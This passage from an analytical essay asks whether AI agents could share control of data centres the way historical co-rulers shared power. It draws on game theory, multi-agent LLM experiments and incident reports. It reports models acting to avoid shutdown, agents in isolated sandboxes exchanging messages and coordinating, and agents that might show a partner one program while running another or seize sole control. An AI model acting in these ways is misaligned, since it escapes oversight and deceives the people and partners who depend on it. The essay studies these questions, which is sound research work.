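The parties to the longest-lasting arrangements were offices or institutions. A bishop has shared the headship of state in Andorra since 1278, and nobody thinks the arrangement changes hands when a new bishop takes office. AI agents could define a party in the same way, for example as whoever holds a certain cryptographic key. That would settle who has the right to half the computing time, but it would not show who is behind a breach. Gradually replacing an agent's parts is therefore a smaller obstacle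 than copying the agent, since states and bishoprics have gone through gradual replacement for centuries.

Copying might make sharing control easier in one respect. A deposed emperor could expect to die, which gave him a strong reason to keep power, but an AI agent that gives up control could leave a stored copy behind. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has committed to preserving its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), partly because some models act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and his co-authors observe that such a promise can reassure an agent only if what survives has the agent's goals. An AI agent could make the same promise to another agent it shares control with, and the same limitation would apply.

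Two agents might also merge into one that pursues a compromise between their goals. This would remove the bargaining problem, since only one agent would be left. But before merging, each would want to check that the new agent would have the goals they agreed on, and nobody can yet do this reliably.

### Promises that the other side can read

AI agents consist of code that another agent might be able to read, and this is the trait most likely to help them share control. Human rulers often failed to share because neither could trust the other's promise. Suppose that two agents have agreed to share a data centre, and each must decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to honour the agreement or try to seize everything. The first number in each cell is the payoff to agent A.

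| | B honours | B seizes |
|---|---|---|
| **A honours** | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| **A seizes** | 80, 0 | 30, 30 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by seizing, whatever the other does. If B honours the agreement, A gets 80 by seizing and 50 by honouring it. If B seizes, A gets 30 by seizing and nothing by honouring the agreement. So both seize and get 30, although each would get 50 if both honoured the agreement.

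Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) showed that the result changes if each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before acting. Suppose both submit the same program, which honours the agreement if the other program is identical to it and seizes otherwise. Both players then get 50. If A switches to any different program, B's program seizes, and A gets at most 30. Neither player gains by switching, even though they play only once and no court enforces the deal.

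He also proved a more general result. Readable programs can sustain any outcome that the players could reach by their own choices, as long as each player gets at least the minimum that the others could hold it to. In this game that minimum is 30, which is also the lower end of the range in Fearon's bargaining example, and that range includes unfair deals as well as fair ones. For instance, programs can sustain an outcome in which B always honours the agreement and A honours it only three times in four, so that A averages 57.5 and B 37.5. They can also leave the players where they started, because if B's program always seizes, A can do no better than seize as well. The agents therefore still have to agree on a bargain, even though readable code makes it possible to keep one.

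Tennenholtz's program is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy would stop the two from matching, and they would then fight. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that avoid this by searching for a mathematical proof that the other side will cooperate, and cooperating if they find one. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two such programs will find these proofs and cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. They need not have identical code, and they never cooperate with a program that defects.

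A simpler method is for each program to simulate the other and copy its action. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses one that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates. If that probability is 5 per cent, a chain of simulations between two such programs ends after about twenty steps on average, and both cooperate. A program that always seizes would get 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 30 = 32.5 against it, well below the 50 from honouring the agreement. However, simulation can leave the players worse off by making new kinds of threat possible, as shown in work by Kovarik and colleagues cited in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025).

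The main objection to applying any of this to AI agents is that inspecting a trained network may not reveal what it will do. The programs in these proofs are a few lines long, whereas a modern AI model consists of billions of numbers. Arbel and colleagues note that anyone with access can examine those numbers but hardly anyone can tell what they mean. Tennenholtz's test avoids this problem because it only checks whether two files are the same. But two agents with identical weights may have different instructions and memories, which can lead them to act differently.

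An agent could also show its partner one program and run another. The theory assumes that each agent reads the program the other actually runs. Two agents in separate buildings would need some way to check this, both at the start and after each handover, when the agent now in control could rewrite itself.

The agents could write a short program to control the data centre, and read that program instead of each other. It could transfer control automatically at the end of each turn. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) reports that when current language models wrote programs that could read one another's code, both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged. A short program is much easier to check for tricks than a neural network, but it helps only if neither agent can tamper with the machine that runs it.

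Partial knowledge may still be useful. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call full transparency a strong assumption, since one agent might only be able to question another, or know that both belong to the same model family. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, programs that could learn more about each other sustained more cooperation. Those were formal programs, though, so the objection about trained networks still applies.

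Human rulers were partly transparent too. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that the same games can model conditional promises between people, and institutions that outsiders can inspect. The Swiss cantons, for example, examined their bailiff's accounts every year. Readable code would let AI agents check what a partner is going to do, as well as what it has done.

### Speed and lifespan

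France and Spain took 24 years to settle who could arrest a trespasser. AI agents might negotiate such terms in seconds, and could also hand over control far more often. In the throne example, the incumbent does better by staying on than by handing over once its chance of winning a war passes 70 per cent. If that chance rises steadily from 50 to 80 per cent over a six-month turn, it passes 70 per cent after four months, so turns of less than four months would keep the rotation stable. But an agent that works faster may also gain strength faster, and could finish seizing control before its partner, or any mediator, had time to respond. Whether speed makes the rotation more stable depends on whether it increases the frequency of handovers more than the rate at which the incumbent gains strength.

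AI agents have no natural lifespan, but neither do states, so this difference from princes matters less than it first seems. Agents would avoid the deaths and disputed successions that ended some joint reigns. An agent that expects to exist for centuries has more to gain from a lasting agreement, but also more to gain from sole control, which would last as long. Many present agents exist only for the length of a task, which may leave them little reason to care about the next turn.

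### Living inside the prize

A prince who gave up a throne usually had land and income of his own, but an AI agent can't run without computing power. If two agents take turns controlling the only data centre where they can run, the agent that hands over control has to trust the other to start it up again.

Suppose handing over control is worth 50 to an agent if its partner later restarts it, and nothing otherwise. Once the chance of staying switched off reaches 40 per cent, handing over is worth at most 50 × 0.6 = 30, which is no more than the agent expects from a war. Rotation is therefore a poor way for agents to share the machines they run on. Dividing the computing time is safer, especially if each agent has some hardware the other can't reach.

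Dependence on hardware can also restrain both agents. Arbel and his co-authors argue that almost any goal requires money, energy and computing power, so the threat of losing them should deter even an agent that cares nothing for the law. If people supply the electricity and replacement chips, they can withhold them from both agents, so the agents are not really free of a higher authority. This would change if the agents came to control the power stations and chip factories.

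### Do present agents resemble protected co-rulers?

Present AI agents work for people or companies, who are subject to human law. Bergedorf and Brčko, where the co-rulers had somebody above them, therefore seem a better guide than Moresnet. The transport formula can be applied to this difference because some past co-rulers had a higher authority and others did not, whereas none could be copied. Of the seven small territories compared earlier, all three that began with some higher authority lasted fifty years, as did two of the four without one. Reweighting gives a fifty-year survival rate of 100 per cent for agents under an operator and 50 per cent for agents with nobody above them, though seven cases are far too few to support either figure.

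AI agents resemble the protected cases in one way, which is that a higher authority can intervene. An operator can usually stop an agent, change its instructions or replace it, which is more power than the emperor had over most princes. If the operator fails to act, a court may be able to make the operator pay for the damage.

Operators often don't know what their agents are doing. Arbel and his co-authors point out that people use agents to avoid making every decision themselves, and that constant monitoring would cost more than the agents are worth. An operator who may be liable for an agent's actions also has a reason to keep those actions hard to trace, whereas a co-ruler in the Empire could identify the partner it was suing.

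Their proposed remedy is a new kind of company, run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people. It could hold property, make contracts and be taken to court, and each of its actions would carry a secure digital certificate. Two such companies sharing a data centre would be quite like Hamburg and Lübeck, which shared a supreme court.

A more basic reason to doubt the comparison is that present AI agents may fit neither the protected cases nor the unprotected ones, because both concern parties that held power in their own right. If two companies send agents to run a data centre together, the companies share control of it. Their agents are more like the bailiffs whom the Swiss cantons sent to Thurgau than like the cantons. A bailiff who left on time after two years showed that the cantons could control him, but he had no claim of his own to give up.

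Hypothetical agents with nobody above them would hold power in that sense, and so would resemble the rulers of Moresnet more closely. But the other differences would also matter most for them. For example, if two such agents disagreed about whether a group of copies counted as one party or seventeen, there would be no court to settle the dispute.

Findings about AI agents that have operators may not apply to agents without them. Steel warns that some changes alter the mechanism itself, so an account that was true before the change no longer holds. Trott quotes Steel's example of a Malaysian village, taken from the anthropologist James Scott. An irrigation scheme let the villagers grow two rice crops a year, and at first both rich and poor gained. But the fields now had to be harvested quickly, and landowners found it better to rent machines than to hire their neighbours. Wages declined, and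 so did the feasts and bonuses rich farmers had used to secure labour for the next harvest. Removing an AI agent's operator could also alter the mechanism, since an agent that hands over control on time because its operator checks may stop doing so once nobody checks.

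## Evidence from experiments and incidents with AI agents

Researchers can't yet observe how AI agents with no operator share anything valuable, but they can have current models play small games and see whether they take turns or avoid overfishing a lake. The players are nearly always large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Each reads the rules and previous moves as text, then replies with its own move.

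### Taking turns in the Battle of the Sexes

The simplest model of rotation is a game with the dated name Battle of the Sexes. A couple want to spend their evenings together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. Suppose an evening together is worth 3 to the one whose favourite they attend and 1 to the other, while an evening apart is worth nothing to either. They can't split one evening between the two events, but they can share the gains by alternating. Ten evenings would be worth:

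| How they choose | Football fan | Ballet fan |
|---|---|---|
| Always football | 30 | 10 |
| Taking turns | 20 | 20 |
| Each always goes to their own favourite | 0 | 0 |
| Each picks at random, choosing their own favourite three times in four | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| The ballet fan alternates but the football fan never gives way | 15 | 5 |

People who play this game repeatedly tend to alternate. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would do the same. The models first played 1,224 ten-round games of many kinds against each other, and did badly at those that required coordination. The researchers then studied the Battle of the Sexes more closely, and also paired the models with simple programs, one of which alternated as people do. GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option, like the football fan in the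 last row. On the figures above, that earns it 15 instead of 20 and also leaves its partner worse off.

GPT-4 still did not alternate when the researchers renamed the options, reordered them or changed the payoffs. Yet when they asked it to predict its partner's moves, it did so correctly from the fifth round. When they asked it to predict first and then choose, it started to alternate in the sixth round. The paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that the predict-first prompt made human participants more likely to believe that they were playing another person.

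GPT-4 is obsolete, so its failure to give way is weak evidence about present agents. The game also leaves out the hardest part of rotation, which is getting someone to give up power they could keep. A football fan who refuses to give way spends the evening alone and gets nothing, whereas a prince who refuses to leave still has the throne. Holding the throne can also make the prince stronger, but an evening at the football gives the fan no such advantage. Alternating in this game therefore shows only that an agent can coordinate, though an agent that can't do even that would probably fail at a real rotation.

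### Later tests of turn-taking

Newer models played the game better, though unevenly. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents coordinated almost perfectly by the last round, GPT-4o agents coordinated moderately, and Llama 3.1 405B agents remained largely uncoordinated. Even Claude's result may not show rotation, because a pair that goes to the football every night is perfectly coordinated without ever taking turns. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) ran the game with prompts in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, and results varied substantially between languages. In English and Arabic, Llama 4 agents often did slightly better when they could not talk to each other.

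A game tests rotation better when the players have a reason to break it. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) includes a game in which two shops each choose between the regular price, a promotion and a price war every round. In a single round, the equilibrium is for both to run a promotion. Over many rounds they can instead take turns, one promoting in odd rounds and the other in even ones, and punish a breach with two rounds of price war.

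Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, played for at least 200 rounds without communicating. The researchers ran 20 such games in each condition. The prompt described the rotation and told each copy to expect the other to follow it. These are the shares of rounds 190 to 200 in which the copies did so:

| How the model chose its moves | Payoffs known | Payoffs learned from noisy results |
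|---|---|---|
| Directly, with its reasoning switched off | 0% | 0% |
| By predicting the other shop's next move first | 0% | 4% |
| By inferring the other shop's strategy and simulating future rounds | 100% | 76% |

The prompt that helped GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes barely helped in the shop game, and the structure of the two games explains why. In the Battle of the Sexes, a player who knows that the partner is going to the ballet does best that evening by going too. In the shop game, if each shop chooses the best reply to the other's next move, both promote all the time. Taking turns benefits them only because of what happens in later rounds. Handing over a throne is like the shop game in this respect, so a co-ruler has to plan ahead.

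The 100 per cent figure is encouraging, but the researchers supplied the rotation and a short list of strategies from which the model inferred what its partner was doing. The result shows that a small model can carry out a rotation designed by someone else, whereas two agents with no operator would have to agree on one themselves.

Other behaviour can also easily be mistaken for turn-taking. For *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran 19,200 ten-round games between pairs of small open models. One type of game was Snowdrift, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and each would rather the other dug. Each gets 3 if both dig and 0 if neither does. If only one digs, the digger gets 1 and the other driver gets 5, so taking turns gives each an average of 3 per round.

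In 583 of 600 pairs of Qwen 2.5 agents that could not communicate, both agents changed their move every round. In 88 per cent of those pairs the two changed together, so both dug one round and neither dug the next, for an average payoff of 1.5. Someone watching only one agent would have thought the pair was taking turns. When each agent could send one non-binding sentence before each move, the rate of switching across all four models and four games in the study fell from 64 to 19 per cent, and average payoffs rose. The agents mostly achieved this by cooperating every round, so they did not need to take turns.

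### Contending for things that cannot be split

The Dining Philosophers, a problem that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra posed in 1965, is about indivisible objects. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, nobody can eat. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave this problem to groups of five agents for up to 30 steps and counted a run as deadlocked if the agents got stuck or ran out of time.

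| Model | Runs | Deadlocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% |
| Random moves | 30 | 13% |

All five models did worse than random moves, though for GPT-5.2 the difference could easily be due to chance. The rules of the game mattered at least as much as the model. Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90 per cent to zero when the agents had three rounds of discussion before each move, but a single round barely helped. The rate also fell to zero when even-numbered philosophers were told in the prompt to reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered ones for the left. The French and Spanish convention of 1901 worked similarly on Pheasant Island, by fixing in advance whose turn it was.

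However, no philosopher could keep a fork, because the software put both forks back on the table after each meal. The experiment therefore tests whether agents can settle who goes first when the software guarantees the handover. This arrangement is closer to Brčko under its supervisor than to Moresnet.

Identical agents can also fail to coordinate because they make the same choices, a difficulty human rulers never had. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked two copies of one model to collect eight balls in ten steps, where a ball counted only if exactly one copy reached for it. With the randomness in the model's choices turned off, the copies never finished. They reached for the same ball, collided, switched their choices in the same way and collided again. Naming one Leader and the other Follower made no difference, because the names didn't determine which copy should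 take which balls.

Asking each copy to predict the other helped, but the predictions were right only about 30 per cent of the time when the copies had to choose different balls. The copies did best when each derived a division of labour from the scene and then took the part that matched its role. Across all the study's tests of this kind, including ones where the agents had to choose the same target, this method succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for prediction. So two copies can share by following a rule both can work out, provided that something distinguishes them.

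There is less evidence on bargaining over indivisible items. *MASTraceBench* (2026) includes a task in which two agents who value items differently divide a pool of them, for example three of one kind and two of another. One agent proposes a split, and the other accepts it or makes the next proposal. Both get nothing if they run out of rounds without agreeing. But the agents can trade one item for another because the pool holds several, and no such trade is possible when the only item is a throne.

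*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models captured more of the possible gains from a deal and more reliably avoided contracts that would leave them worse off. But those models were negotiating supply contracts, whose terms are much easier to adjust than the succession to a throne. The laboratory games closest to a war of succession are contests in which every rival spends money or effort and one wins the whole prize. Economists have studied people in such contests, but *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of research comparing people and language models, found no published study comparing the two in either of the standard kinds of contest.

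### Managing a common resource

Having several agents fish the same lake tests whether they can leave something valuable intact when each could take more. It does not test whether they can share something that can't be divided, because they can divide the catch.

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave five agents a lake with 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills each time and each agent ends the year with 120 tons. If they take everything in the first month, each gets 20 tons and no fish remain. The researchers tested fifteen models, with five runs in the lake and five in each of two equivalent settings, a pasture and a river.

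Many of the models destroyed the resource within about a month. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for the full year in 8 of its 15 runs, and Claude 3 Opus did so in 7. With so few runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-4o's success rate is about 27 to 79 per cent. Its success rate fell to a third when a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined an established group. Agents overused the resource less when they could talk, and did better when the prompt made them consider what would happen if everybody took too much.

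Those models are obsolete too, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) put several of them in a similar commons where the agents could die out. In one version where the models reasoned before acting, groups running Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 62 per cent of the possible harvest, but on average only 1.4 agents survived. Groups running GPT-5.4 Mini did no better on survival and harvested less. In some other versions, no agent running GPT-5.4 Mini survived. The rules differ from those of the 2024 game, so the numbers do not show whether models have improved.

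Better reasoning may make agents less cooperative. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which agents could pay to punish others who did not contribute to a common fund. Models built for reasoning declined to pay for punishment more often than other models, and they contributed less themselves. This result matters for shared rule without a higher authority, where the co-rulers have to give up some of their own resources to punish breaches.

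*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* also notes that earlier simulations of this kind gave every agent the same rights. Its own simulation gives one agent the formal right to take everything left in the pool. Under a rotation, each party holds that position in turn, so games with equal rights leave out the situation in which sharing is most likely to fail.

### People and models in the same games

The fifteen studies in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* had mixed results. GPT-3.5 was fairer than people when dividing money with a stranger, and models were on average more cooperative in some repeated games, but they were worse at the Battle of the Sexes.

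One difference concerns the expectations about the future that hold a rotation together. People cooperate more in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if the game may go on, because the other player can retaliate later for a betrayal. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reports that models do this too, but that they also cooperate notably more when a game is described as open-ended and the chance of another round is zero. Retaliation is impossible in that case, so the models may be responding to the description. Prussia and the Netherlands could count on each other to care about the consequences of a breach, whereas a model that reacts to words might behave differently if somebody reworded the treaty.

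Wargames bring the comparison closer to relations between states. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had experts and language models play through a US-China crisis. The models and experts made similar choices on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model. The models' aggressiveness also changed with the instructions. It also mattered whether the researchers simulated a discussion among team members or simply asked what the team would do. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange, and the models failed to reflect the individual players' backgrounds and preferences.

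That study is now mainly of historical interest, because its models are several generations old. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put newer frontier models in simulated nuclear crises. Earlier researchers had asked people how they would react to AI in nuclear decisions, or theorised about how a machine would reason, but had little data on what the machines chose. Payne had argued in 2021 that AI systems lack the bodily and emotional basis of human judgement about war, which could make their judgement better or worse.

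If he is right about fear, the analogy with human rulers is missing something important, because fear of retaliation may have kept the peace in Moresnet. An agent could still keep a bargain because it calculated that retaliation would leave it worse off. But a model loses nothing by launching a simulated missile, so a simulated crisis can't easily show whether that calculation would restrain it.

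### Separate agents that acted together

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in a cybersecurity evaluation, in separate sandboxes meant to isolate them from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they exchanged messages anyway and that many acted together over several days. Greenblatt was one of three people who investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* cites METR's figures of more than 70,000 messages and about 700 agents acting together.

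The argument from shared rule assumes that the rulers are rivals, but these agents did not behave as rivals. A co-ruler would in effect be dealing with them as one large party.

The agents in the lake, philosopher and shop experiments were all copies of a single model. If copies share a lake peacefully, they may never have been real rivals, and their success would then be poor evidence about agents with conflicting goals. However, the copies had separate scores and often emptied the lake, so they do not always act as a single agent. Pairing models from different companies, with different instructions, would be a better test of rivalry.

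Nobody can calculate from incidents like this how often agents cooperate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies and wants the companies to log them systematically. Until they do, the public mostly hears about cases where agents caused trouble and somebody noticed and chose to disclose it. The known incidents are therefore a selected sample, much like the treaties that survive.

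### Can experiments replace the history?

Experiments can test AI agents directly, which gives them one advantage over history as evidence for the weak conclusion that AI agents could share control. The two shops kept up a rotation despite an incentive to break it, which shows, without any comparison to princes, that present models can do this in a game.

Experiments are much less useful for estimating how often sharing would last. The same model went from 0 to 100 per cent in the shop game, and from 90 per cent deadlock to none at the philosophers' table, because the researchers changed the procedure. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) likewise found that agents tended to cooperate when the prompt covered several rounds and made clear that one side's gain need not be the other's loss. A success rate from such a study describes a model together with its prompt. To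 apply that rate to two future agents with no operator, we would have to choose the prompt that best represents them. This is the reference class problem again, and here researchers can create as many classes as they like by writing new prompts.

These results also become outdated quickly. Akata and her colleagues first released their findings on GPT-4 in 2023, and by the time the journal published them, *FAIRGAME* had already tested GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, on the same game. Historians' figures for a condominium such as Moresnet can be wrong, but the case itself no longer changes. The findings most likely to hold for newer models are those that follow from the structure of a game, such as why predicting a partner's next move is not enough to sustain a rotation.

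The most serious limitation is that the stakes were simulated. The shops could win only points, and nothing a shop did in one round made it harder to dislodge in the next. The number of turns, however, was comparable to that of a real case. The shops played 200 rounds, and the policing of Pheasant Island has changed hands about 250 times since 1901.

Researchers could at least put that second feature into a game. Agents from rival companies could take turns holding a resource, with the holder growing stronger each round and no software forcing it to give the resource up. If the agents stopped handing over at about the point where they began to benefit more from staying, as in the throne example, that would be evidence that Fearon's model describes them as well as it describes princes. If they kept handing over long after it was against their interest, researchers would need to find out whether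 the agents valued the agreement or had simply learned in training to do what seems to be expected of them in a prompt.
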